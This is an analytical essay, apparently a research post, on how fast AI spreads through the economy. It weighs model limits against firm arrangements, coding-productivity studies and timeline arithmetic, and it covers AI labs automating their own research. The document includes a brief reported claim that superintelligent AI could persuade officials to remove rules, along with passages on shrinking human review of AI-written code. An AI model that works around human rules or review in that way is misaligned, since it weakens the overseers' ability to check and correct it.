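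The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* adds cases where a technology existed for decades and people still didn't use it. The London Underground employs drivers on lines that could run with fewer or none, and nuclear power's share of the world's energy has been flat since the 1990s. Some of the essay's technical arguments, such as its doubts about further scaling, look weaker now than they did in 2023. The cases about institutions are still sound, because the obstacle in them was never a lack of better technology. But they were chosen to support the argument, and it would be just as easy to list technologies that spread quickly despite opposition.

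The main argument against using history is that AI changes while it spreads. Earlier technologies improved too, but a factory that bought a motor in 1900 still had the same motor ten years later. A firm with a chatbot subscription gets a better model every few months without doing anything. As a result, neither the ceiling (K) nor the growth rate (r) in the logistic formula stays fixed. A firm that had no use for AI in 2024 may have one in 2027, which raises K, and an existing user's good results may persuade other firms sooner, which raises r. The acceleration in the BTOS during 2026 fits this explanation, but a fall in prices or a change in fashion could produce the same pattern.

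Rapid improvement in AI can also slow its adoption. A company that spends a year building its procedures around one model may find that the next model makes half of that work unnecessary. Waiting is therefore sometimes sensible, and a manager who knows this will use AI for small tasks and put off redesigning the company's procedures.

AI might also do some of its own installation. In David's account, factories needed new buildings and people who knew how to plan them, and electric motors could not help with the planning. An AI agent can already write software that connects a firm's systems, move data between them, draft new procedures and answer staff's questions about them, though it can't do physical construction. If planning and software make up most of the cost of reorganising an office, capable agents could shorten a process that took factories decades.

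Cowen would presumably reply that this only moves the bottleneck. He expects people to become the limit on any work they share with AI, so much of a better model's extra ability would be wasted on that work. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the speed of regulators would determine how many reached patients. An AI agent also cannot agree on a firm's behalf to close a department or accept legal liability for a mistake.

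Both sides are probably right about different parts of the economy. The history of the electric motor is a good guide to AI adoption in hospitals, factories and construction, where reorganising work means changing buildings, equipment or rules. It is a worse guide to adoption in software companies, consultancies and much of finance, where the product and the tools are mostly text and code. If agents can help install themselves, the share of work done with AI in these industries should start to rise much faster than the number of firms using it. Checking for that would test the historical comparison better than any national adoption rate.

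## Does limited use mean that AI cannot yet do the work?

Generative AI assisted with only 6.3% of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026. The models may lack something that most work requires, or they may already be able to do much more, but firms haven't given them the right files, changed procedures or trained staff. If the models are the obstacle, low use is a reason to doubt short capability timelines. If firms are, it provides little evidence about what AI can do but is a reason to expect a long diffusion gap.

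### What each explanation predicts

New firms can buy the same models as old firms but have no old procedures to replace. If old procedures are the obstacle, new firms should use AI far more than old firms that do the same work, but a firm's age shouldn't matter if the obstacle is the models. A better model, by contrast, changes what AI can do without changing the firm.

| Comparison | If the models fall short | If firms haven't arranged for AI |
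|---|---|---|
| New and old firms doing the same work | Similar use | Much more use at new firms |
| Sectors with few rules and with many | Use depends on the type of work | More use where there are few rules |
| People who already use AI heavily | Gains soon reach a limit | Large gains |
| Release of a better model | Use rises within months | Little change until firms reorganise |

Younger firms do use AI more, as Yotzov and colleagues found in their survey of executives. But young firms are probably more common in industries such as software, so the type of work they do may explain part of the difference.

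Regulation seems to limit AI adoption less than one might expect. Finance is one of the most tightly regulated industries in the United States and one of the heaviest users of AI, while retail is less regulated and has an adoption rate of around 14%. Regulation could still limit what banks do with AI after adopting it. The best evidence on heavy users and new models comes from programmers, discussed below.

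### Patel's argument from hiring

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known case that the models fall short. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that large companies had not used AI to transform their work because the models were not capable enough, rather than because managers were too stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. Short text-in, text-out tasks like these should suit language models well, but he rated the results five out of ten.

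Patel's main complaint was that he couldn't teach the models. A human editor learns from corrections and is far more useful after six months, but a model forgets most of what it learned in a session once the session ends. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

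In December he turned this into a general argument, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, and called slow diffusion "cope" for missing capabilities. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI as capable as a human worker would be easier to take on than a human. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with its other copies. Employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but every copy of a vetted model is the same.
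2. Firms hire humans all the time, despite the trouble and the risk.
3. If such an AI existed, firms would therefore buy its labour quickly. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so spending on AI would run to trillions.
4. AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, or about one ten-thousandth of what it should have been.
5. So the models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

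The figure in step 4 is somewhat too large. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel put the argument to Anthropic's chief executive and estimated human wages at over $50 trillion a year. One ten-thousandth of $50 trillion is $5 billion, and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. But a thousandfold gap would support the conclusion just as well.

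A bigger problem is that the argument shows only that no model could simply replace a typical knowledge worker, and Amodei agreed that AI was not yet at that level. Suppose an AI could do 60% of the tasks in a job as well as a person and none of the rest. No firm could hire it instead of a person, so AI revenue would stay far below the wage bill. To benefit, a firm would have to split up the job and give people the remaining tasks, which takes time. Spending would then be low both because the AI couldn't do the whole job and because firms were slow to reorganize, and we couldn't tell from it whether AI could do 20% of the job or 60%.

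Step 1 is also doubtful. A new employee fits into contracts, laws and procedures that firms have used for decades, and AI doesn't yet. Amodei said that before programmers at a large company can use Claude Code, the product has to pass legal, security and compliance checks, someone has to set up accounts, and executives have to be convinced that it is worth perhaps $50 million. By his account, individual developers and start-ups adopt a new product many months before large companies do. They use the same product for much the same work, so missing capability is a poor explanation for the delay. However, Amodei has an interest in giving this account, and a delay of months is much shorter than the decades that electrification took.

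### The replies by Mowshowitz and Lambert

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the June essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thought that models stuck at the level of mid-2025 could still transform the economy, because people would build new ways of working around what the models do well. Making people useful at their jobs takes enormous effort. An American doctor spends four years in medical school and about four more in residency, and in many other jobs an employer loses money on a new employee for years. Hardly anyone has put that much work into fitting an AI to one job. Mowshowitz thought it was sensible to hold off while models were improving so fast, but he expected the investment to become worthwhile before long, whether or not progress stalled.

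His claim about models stuck at the level of mid-2025 is hard to test because models have kept improving. Mowshowitz also noted that Patel is exceptionally good at his job, so his work is probably harder to automate than most white-collar work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, suspected that some simple extra training would fix the models' problems with Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company yet offered such training as an easy-to-use feature. In that case, the obstacle for Patel was the lack of a product. But Greenblatt also thought that most useful tasks were beyond the models of 2025 for other reasons. In programming, for example, he thought they were often confused.

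The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected to a different claim, that AI needs a breakthrough before it can learn as humans do. He accepts that the ability is missing, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as saying that developers only need to "keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from the way humans learn. More recently, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicted that models would become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years without becoming dramatically different in nature.

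Amodei said users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the company's code before it starts. Patel replied that programming is unusual, since few other jobs have so much of the necessary knowledge written down.

This seems right, and it makes the two explanations harder to separate than the table above suggests. If a job depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, either a model that learned on the job or a firm that wrote the knowledge down could close the gap. Whether we attribute the gap to the model's abilities or to how the firm organizes its work depends partly on which would be easier to fix.

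### Patel's position in late 2026

Patel has since greatly shortened his timeline, but he still gives the same reason for AI's limited use at work. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, repeated that the models' poor learning ability makes them less productive, and gave the example that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

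He thinks AI could take over AI research while it is still bad at most jobs, because many results in AI research, as in mathematics, can be checked automatically. The automated researchers would then develop the missing abilities. So even if low use means that AI can't yet do the work, it may not be far from doing it.

### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Research on complementary investment found that the computers firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, built new skills and let more people make decisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites this research to explain why returns from AI vary so much.

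This kind of investment can make measured productivity fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Employees who rewrite procedures or clean up data are making something valuable, but statistics mostly don't count it as output.

| | Employees reorganising | Gain from AI for the others | Weekly output | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 5% | 90 × 1.05 = 94.5 | −5.5% |
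| Year 2 | 5 | 10% | 95 × 1.10 = 104.5 | +4.5% |
| Year 3 | 0 | 20% | 100 × 1.20 = 120 | +20% |

If we count the reorganisation as output worth ten units, the firm's productivity rose by 4.5% even in the first year. Someone who left out that output and looked only at the first year would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive.

Now suppose that adoption is spreading quickly, so that 60 such firms are in their first year, 30 are in their second and 10 are in their third. Their average gain is

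(60 × −5.5% + 30 × 4.5% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 100 = 0.05%.

An economist would find no effect, although every one of these firms is on its way to a gain of 20%.

This could help explain why about nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity, but it probably isn't the main reason. A firm is on the curve only if it makes the investment. Most American adopters still use AI narrowly, and just 9% of British adopters reported higher costs, so these firms don't seem to have begun reorganising. A dip in productivity also doesn't guarantee a later rise, because a firm can reorganise around a tool that never works well enough.

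### Data, liability, skills and what firms name as barriers

Before an AI can read all of a company's files in minutes, it needs permission to see them, and firms have good reasons to restrict access to salaries, customer records and legal advice. Amodei gave examples of the small jobs this creates, such as changing the security settings or replacing an old program that checks software before release. Claude can write the replacement, but a person has to know it is needed and ask for it.

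There is less evidence about liability. Mowshowitz once paid a prestigious accounting firm that forgot to include his city tax, and he expects people to hold AI to a much higher standard than they hold such firms, as they do with self-driving cars. If he is right, AI could be kept out of a job even when it would do the work better than the people now doing it.

In the British government's survey, AI adopters most often named limited skills or understanding as a barrier, and non-adopters most often named the lack of a clear business case. *Data Security and Lack of Trust Among Top AI Concerns* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of small-business owners had faced barriers to investing in AI. In another survey, described in *New report claims that while insufficient budget is the biggest barrier to* (Hale, 2026), lack of money was the top barrier, but the managers mostly thought a larger budget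 alone wouldn't help, because of problems with data and misaligned priorities.

Most of these answers fit both explanations. A firm that doesn't trust AI may have watched it make mistakes, or may never have tried it. "No clear business case" can mean that the tool doesn't work, or that nobody has worked out what to use it for. Among the American finance executives whose firms had not invested in AI, 42% said more directly that the technology was too immature, but firms that haven't invested are not the best judges of what it can do.

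### What happened when a software company removed most of the obstacles

Programming is the best available test because most of what a programmer needs to know is in writing and software companies record nearly every step. He et al. studied a mid-sized company that paid for AI coding tools with no limit on users or tokens. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.) Budget, permission and reluctant managers therefore hardly held its engineers back.

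The company reached its target, but it took ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and attribute a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods give increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

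Gains varied widely around the average. The heaviest users produced about three times as many pull requests nine months after they started, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. This pattern could mean that most people haven't learned to use the AI tools they have. It could also arise from how the researchers grouped developers. They sorted them by how much they ended up using AI, and people who were becoming more productive anyway may have used it more.

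Starting to use AI also raised output by 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones. This resembles the table's comparison of new and old firms, except that here the employer and tools are the same for both groups. Old code may come with old procedures, but it is also written with older technology, which the models may handle less well. The result therefore doesn't settle whether the procedures or the models' limitations explain the gap.

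The response to better models doesn't settle the question either. After each of three major releases, the researchers could not detect larger gains among developers who used AI than among those who didn't. By the last release, however, only 36 developers were working without AI, and even they could benefit from new models through automated code review. Programmers do seem to respond quickly when models improve. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose fastest after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and eventually reached about 90%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, also found that gains followed the timing of major model launches.

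### The work that remains after AI has written the code

At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. The company let software do much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

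The same thing may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found less human review where there were more signs of automation. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, so the automated reviews at least didn't cause obvious failures. Part of the bottleneck was evidently the company's own decision about who had to check the work, which it was free to change. The reversal rate doesn't show whether the code will be harder to maintain in a few years.

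Merging a pull request is only one stage in making a finished product. Demirer and colleagues measured what happened at each stage after developers adopted AI tools by comparing them with similar developers a year earlier.

| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
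| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. These figures are not quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the business school MIT Sloan, that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

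Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero they are only useful in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so 0.25 is low. If we give the two inputs equal weight for the sake of illustration, the formula for one stage is

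output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is the human effort that follows, and both start at 1. (The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25.) If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. If C became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. But if C is 2.8 and AI then made the human stage twice as productive as well, output would rise by 127%.

In a process like this, final output can rise only slightly even when AI does its own part extremely well. Improving the AI at that part would add almost nothing to output. A model that could also review and release software might increase output suddenly and by a large amount, which a forecaster who extended the trend in releases would fail to predict.

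The model doesn't show why people still do the later stages. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of these stages involve technical tasks that AI isn't good at, but also blamed workflows that date from before AI. Demirer suggested smaller teams, with more people working on releases and maintenance. Both explanations of low use therefore apply within a single production process.

Customers can also be a bottleneck. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Yet total use of new apps during their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, and a growing share of the apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

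### How far the evidence from 2026 separates the explanations

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the time AI saved each American user stayed at around 5% of working hours. Patel points out that over roughly the same period, models went from barely solving high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If a general lack of intelligence had been limiting use at work, such a large improvement should have increased the time saved.

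This doesn't refute Patel's own version of the argument, however, because proving a theorem doesn't require months of learning on the job. The models may have improved enormously at things that few jobs need. The survey is also bad at recording long tasks that people hand to agents, so it may have missed some of the response.

The best evidence that arrangements matter is that the same models give very different results in different places. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied produced perhaps 46% more pull requests because of AI, while the average AI user in the United States saves 5.5% of working time. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 of them a day to over $7,000 in a single summer. The work of these developers and researchers suits AI unusually well, so the comparison exaggerates what better arrangements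 would do for everyone else.

But even a company with few obstacles to using AI only doubled its pull requests, and it still needed its programmers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also lists running a business among the things AI still struggles with. An experimental business run by AI has no old procedures or nervous managers that could explain the difficulty.

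For programming and other work where most of the knowledge is written down, unchanged procedures and the steps people still do probably explain most of the shortfall. For work like Patel's video editing, a missing ability is the more likely explanation. National averages mix the two kinds of work, so they can't show which explanation matters more overall.

For better evidence, an employer could run an experiment in which all teams use the same model, but randomly chosen teams get the time and help to write down everything a newcomer would need to know. If those teams then handed far more of their work to the model, working arrangements were the obstacle; if not, the obstacle was probably the model. The release of a model that learns on the job would provide the opposite test, especially at firms that had changed nothing to prepare for it.

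## Does slow adoption delay transformative AI, or only its effects?

Slow adoption delays AI's effects on the economy almost by definition. It delays the technology as well only if AI companies need ordinary customers' money, data or goodwill to keep improving their models. A simple sum helps to keep the two possibilities apart:

date of impact = date of capability + diffusion gap

If the gap between capability and impact grows by a year and nothing else changes, the capability arrives on the same date and the impact comes a year later. If slow adoption also delays research, the capability arrives later too, and the impact comes more than a year later.

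### Adding the two parts

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated both parts in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His diffusion gap runs from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs. He gives the gap a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. The ten-year figure is a rough guess based on the personal computer, which he reckons took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them.

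Alexander worked on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress. He mostly defers to that group on when AGI will arrive, so his dates are not an independent check on theirs.

Adding the two medians gives 2034 + 10 = 2044. His most likely scenario is earlier, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. But the median of the sum is probably later than 2044, because both estimates have a long tail of late outcomes. The table shows this with four equally likely arrival dates and four equally likely gaps, chosen to match his percentages.

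| AGI arrives | 2-year gap | 6-year gap | 15-year gap | 30-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 2033 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 2031 | 2033 | 2037 | 2046 | 2061 |
| 2039 | 2041 | 2045 | 2054 | 2069 |
| 2055 | 2057 | 2061 | 2070 | 2085 |

The two longest gaps are only illustrations, because Alexander gives no figure beyond his median. He expects other changes to have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, all 16 dates are equally likely. Half are 2046 or earlier and the rest are 2054 or later, so the median is about 2050. A quarter fall before 2040.

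### When the gap depends on the date

The date AGI arrives and the gap before its impact are probably not independent. AI that arrives later may spread faster, because it is more capable and because firms will have had longer to get used to weaker versions. In the extreme case, AGI in 2027 goes with the 30-year gap, 2031 with the 15-year gap, and so on down to 2055 with the two-year gap. The impact then comes in 2057, 2046, 2045 or 2057. It never comes before 2040, and it comes in the same year whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2055.

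Early arrival could also go with a short gap. If automated AI research brings AGI early, it may soon produce something much stronger, which could help firms install it. In the extreme case, the four dates are 2029, 2037, 2054 and 2085, half of them before 2040. Alexander's reasons mostly support this pattern, since he lists self-improvement as a reason both for earlier AGI and for superhuman AI to follow quickly. A forecaster who adds the same ten years to every capability date will miss this, and will probably give too little weight to very early impacts.

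AI can also improve during the gap. Suppose AGI arrives in 2034 and would take ten years to spread at a steady pace. Superhuman AI follows four years later (Alexander's median), when the spread is 40% complete, and triples the pace from then on. The remaining six years shrink to two, and the impact comes in 2040 instead of 2044. The tripling is an assumption, and Alexander's ten years already allow for some help from AI, so this is not a correction to his estimate.

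Better AI can't shorten a waiting period set by law. Alexander thinks a gap longer than ten years would almost certainly be due to regulation, though he notes that regulators delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

Because his median wait for superhuman AI is shorter than his median gap, he expects that superhuman AI will usually exist before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading. Many firms would then be adopting AI far stronger than the roughly human-level kind. Slow adoption could therefore delay the effects and make them more sudden.

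### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI's arrival will have a specific date. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and the bomb changed the world at once, but they expect neither to be true of AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that an AI could outperform a medical researcher only if society let it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't do. They see similar obstacles in virtually every job. Whether an AI meets the definition therefore depends on the world around it as well as on the model, and no laboratory test can settle the question. They conclude that until AI is in use everywhere,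 we won't know whether it could automate real work.

They also think AI has to learn some of what it needs in real workplaces. Their original paper, quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, compares driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. This took more than two decades because each round had to be safe before the next could be much larger. Learning is also slow in drug testing and economic policy, because experiments on people are costly and societies limit them.

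How quickly a capable system spreads depends on how quickly people and institutions develop products, train workers, reorganise firms and settle the law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. They found about 50 applications that predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, meant to detect sepsis in hospital patients, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

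Sudden mass unemployment is unlikely on this view, because people move to tasks that AI does not yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%. That growth was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

The claim about testing goes too far. We could learn most of what we want to know about whether AI can review contracts from a few dozen law firms that had reorganised around it, without every firm adopting it. But the weaker version is convincing. For jobs where mistakes have serious consequences and knowledge is unwritten, the date when AI can do the work will stay uncertain until some employers have tried using it, so slow adoption will delay the discovery.

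Narayanan and Kapoor are less sure about AI research. They expect computing costs, the need for real-world data and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas to limit how much AI can speed up that research. But they accept that self-improvement might remove the limits on progress in AI methods and have some sudden effects, even if most of the economy adopted AI slowly. They want early warning systems for that possibility.

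### Cowen's bottlenecks

Tyler Cowen's argument, by contrast, would hold even if everyone agreed on the date of AGI. He expects the slowest sectors, and the people who work alongside AI, to limit how much AI can do for the economy. Simple arithmetic shows that this limit can be tight.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half in industries that adopt AI and half in industries that don't, and each worker produces one unit. People want equal amounts of the two kinds of output, such as one unit of software for every unit of health care. If AI makes workers in the adopting industries ten times as productive, those industries need fewer workers, and the rest move to the other industries. The two outputs are equal when about 9 workers remain in the adopting industries and about 91 work in the others. Each group of industries then produces about 91 units instead of 50.

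| Productivity in the half that adopts AI | Workers in the slow half | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 67 | 33% |
| 10 times | 91 | 82% |
| 100 times | 99 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100% |

If consumers always buy the output of the fast and slow halves of the economy in fixed proportions, total output can at most double, however good AI becomes, unless the slow half changes too. Workers and spending drift towards the slow sectors, which economists call cost disease. Real consumers are more flexible and would buy more software if it became very cheap, so the actual limit is looser.

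This is a strong argument against explosive growth soon after AGI. It has little bearing on when AGI arrives, because the workers in the slow half don't build AI. For the argument to apply to AGI's arrival, AI research would need a slow half of its own, and the most obvious candidate is the computing power needed to run experiments.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Doctors began asking ChatGPT about treatment plans without needing a hospital director's approval. In one study the project cites, 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey of government employees found that 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

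These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because they count people who use AI at all or often. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a plan has any red flags is counted, but still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about systems that make consequential decisions themselves. A hospital could be slow to adopt such systems even if many of its doctors use chatbots.

The reply is more persuasive about learning. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours, so driving doesn't inherently take two decades of practice to learn. The AI Futures Project concludes that current AI uses its data poorly, and sees no reason why future AI should do the same. Teenagers start with years of experience of the physical world, but the example still shows that the slow loop in driverless cars came from the limits of one generation of technology.

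The reply's central point is that wide adoption isn't needed. The AI Futures Project's thesis depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies matter most, because AI that speeds up their research leads to better AI. They face little regulation, know how to use the models and can start using a new one before anyone else. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by persuading officials to remove rules.

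Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's role in AI research would grow gradually, without a single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project agrees but does not find this reassuring, because an exponential curve is gradual at every point and can still become very steep.

### Adoption inside AI companies

AI companies already use AI far more than other companies do. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in a given week, 95% of active users at OpenAI use plugins, which give an AI agent instructions for a particular job and connect it to company data. The share is 21% at the customers OpenAI calls frontier firms and 9% at typical ones. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI produces more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex. The lawyers came to rely on it around April 2026, within months of having a capable tool.

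AI use at OpenAI has grown fastest among researchers. The median researcher used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 13 times as many for legal staff. Token counts exaggerate the growth in useful work, so how often the agents succeed matters more.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates this. In October, agents working without help completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

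Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. At 23% success, each attempt saves 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.19 hours on average. At 46% it saves 0.88 hours, nearly five times as much. This may be one reason use has grown so quickly. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

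People at OpenAI still do much of the thinking. In interviews, they complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they thought Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The median respondent to a survey of 101 people would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. That is a large share, but most would not give up half.

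OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, warns that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures. Evaluators at METR therefore tried to measure progress itself at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they spent 11 weeks on internal data about models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main estimate is that models are improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the increase. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

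The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of this assessment. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. That fits METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, close to the 0.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI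 researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff at AI companies report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research work that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Adjust the group's full model to match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

None of these methods uses a figure for adoption by ordinary firms. If every business outside the AI industry had stopped adopting AI in the summer, the first three estimates would not have changed. The methods also share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among four independent estimates would be. If the true acceleration is 1.4 rather than 1.9, AI's contribution falls to about 1.3, which is much less surprising.

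The futurist Ramez Naam argues that AI performs much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest, even at AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by extrapolating METR's benchmark results. The extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. This supports an important part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since AI companies have few of the institutional obstacles that slow everyone else. It is weaker evidence against the November forecast, which depends more on the measured pace of progress than on task lengths. But METR measured that pace mostly on tasks with clear answers, and Naam's comparison gives reason to doubt that AI is improving as fast at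 messier research.

### Does adoption feed back into capability?

Even if AI companies can automate their own research, they may still need the rest of the economy to pay for it. Lifland and colleagues found in August that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. Capability was rising by about 15 points a year on this index. They use revenue to estimate how close AI is to automating programming, so in their model capability causes revenue. If a company spent its revenue on chips, revenue would also increase capability.

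How much that link matters depends on who pays for the chips. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 billion on computing power in a year, $40 billion of it from customers and $60 billion from investors, and that this spending normally triples every year. The last column shows how far behind schedule the company would fall if revenue were a quarter lower than planned.

| | From customers | From investors | Total | Delay in computing power |
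|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | $40bn | $60bn | $100bn | None |
| Investors keep to the plan | $30bn | $60bn | $90bn | 5 weeks |
| Investors pay half | $30bn | $30bn | $60bn | 5½ months |

Slow adoption hardly delays progress in AI capabilities while investors are willing to pay in advance. If disappointing sales made them unwilling, the delay would be several times larger, and it would keep growing if they stayed away. Investing ahead of use therefore makes capabilities less dependent on adoption for a while, but it also makes a sudden stop in investment more damaging. Better algorithms could make up for part of the loss.

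There is little sign of such a stop. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, revenue at the leading AI companies has overtaken what *AI 2027* predicted. An earlier comparison had put revenue at 80% of the predicted level and the speed-up from AI at only 17% of it, so customers were evidently paying before AI had transformed the research. A few heavy users can also provide much of the revenue, so AI companies would not necessarily run short of money if the share of firms using AI stayed flat. The limit may instead be computing power. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage around 2028, and higher sales would not relieve it if the chips had not been made.

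The second possible link is data. ChatGPT already had a few hundred million conversations a day when the AI Futures Project wrote its reply, so its developers would learn very little from another million office workers asking for help with emails, but they might learn a great deal from the first hundred hospitals to let AI run a ward. How much developers learn depends on whether adoption reaches new kinds of work and whether those employers let AI companies learn from the results. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the August update, guesses that including data in the group's model would lengthen its timelines a little, particularly where artificial data is a poor substitute.

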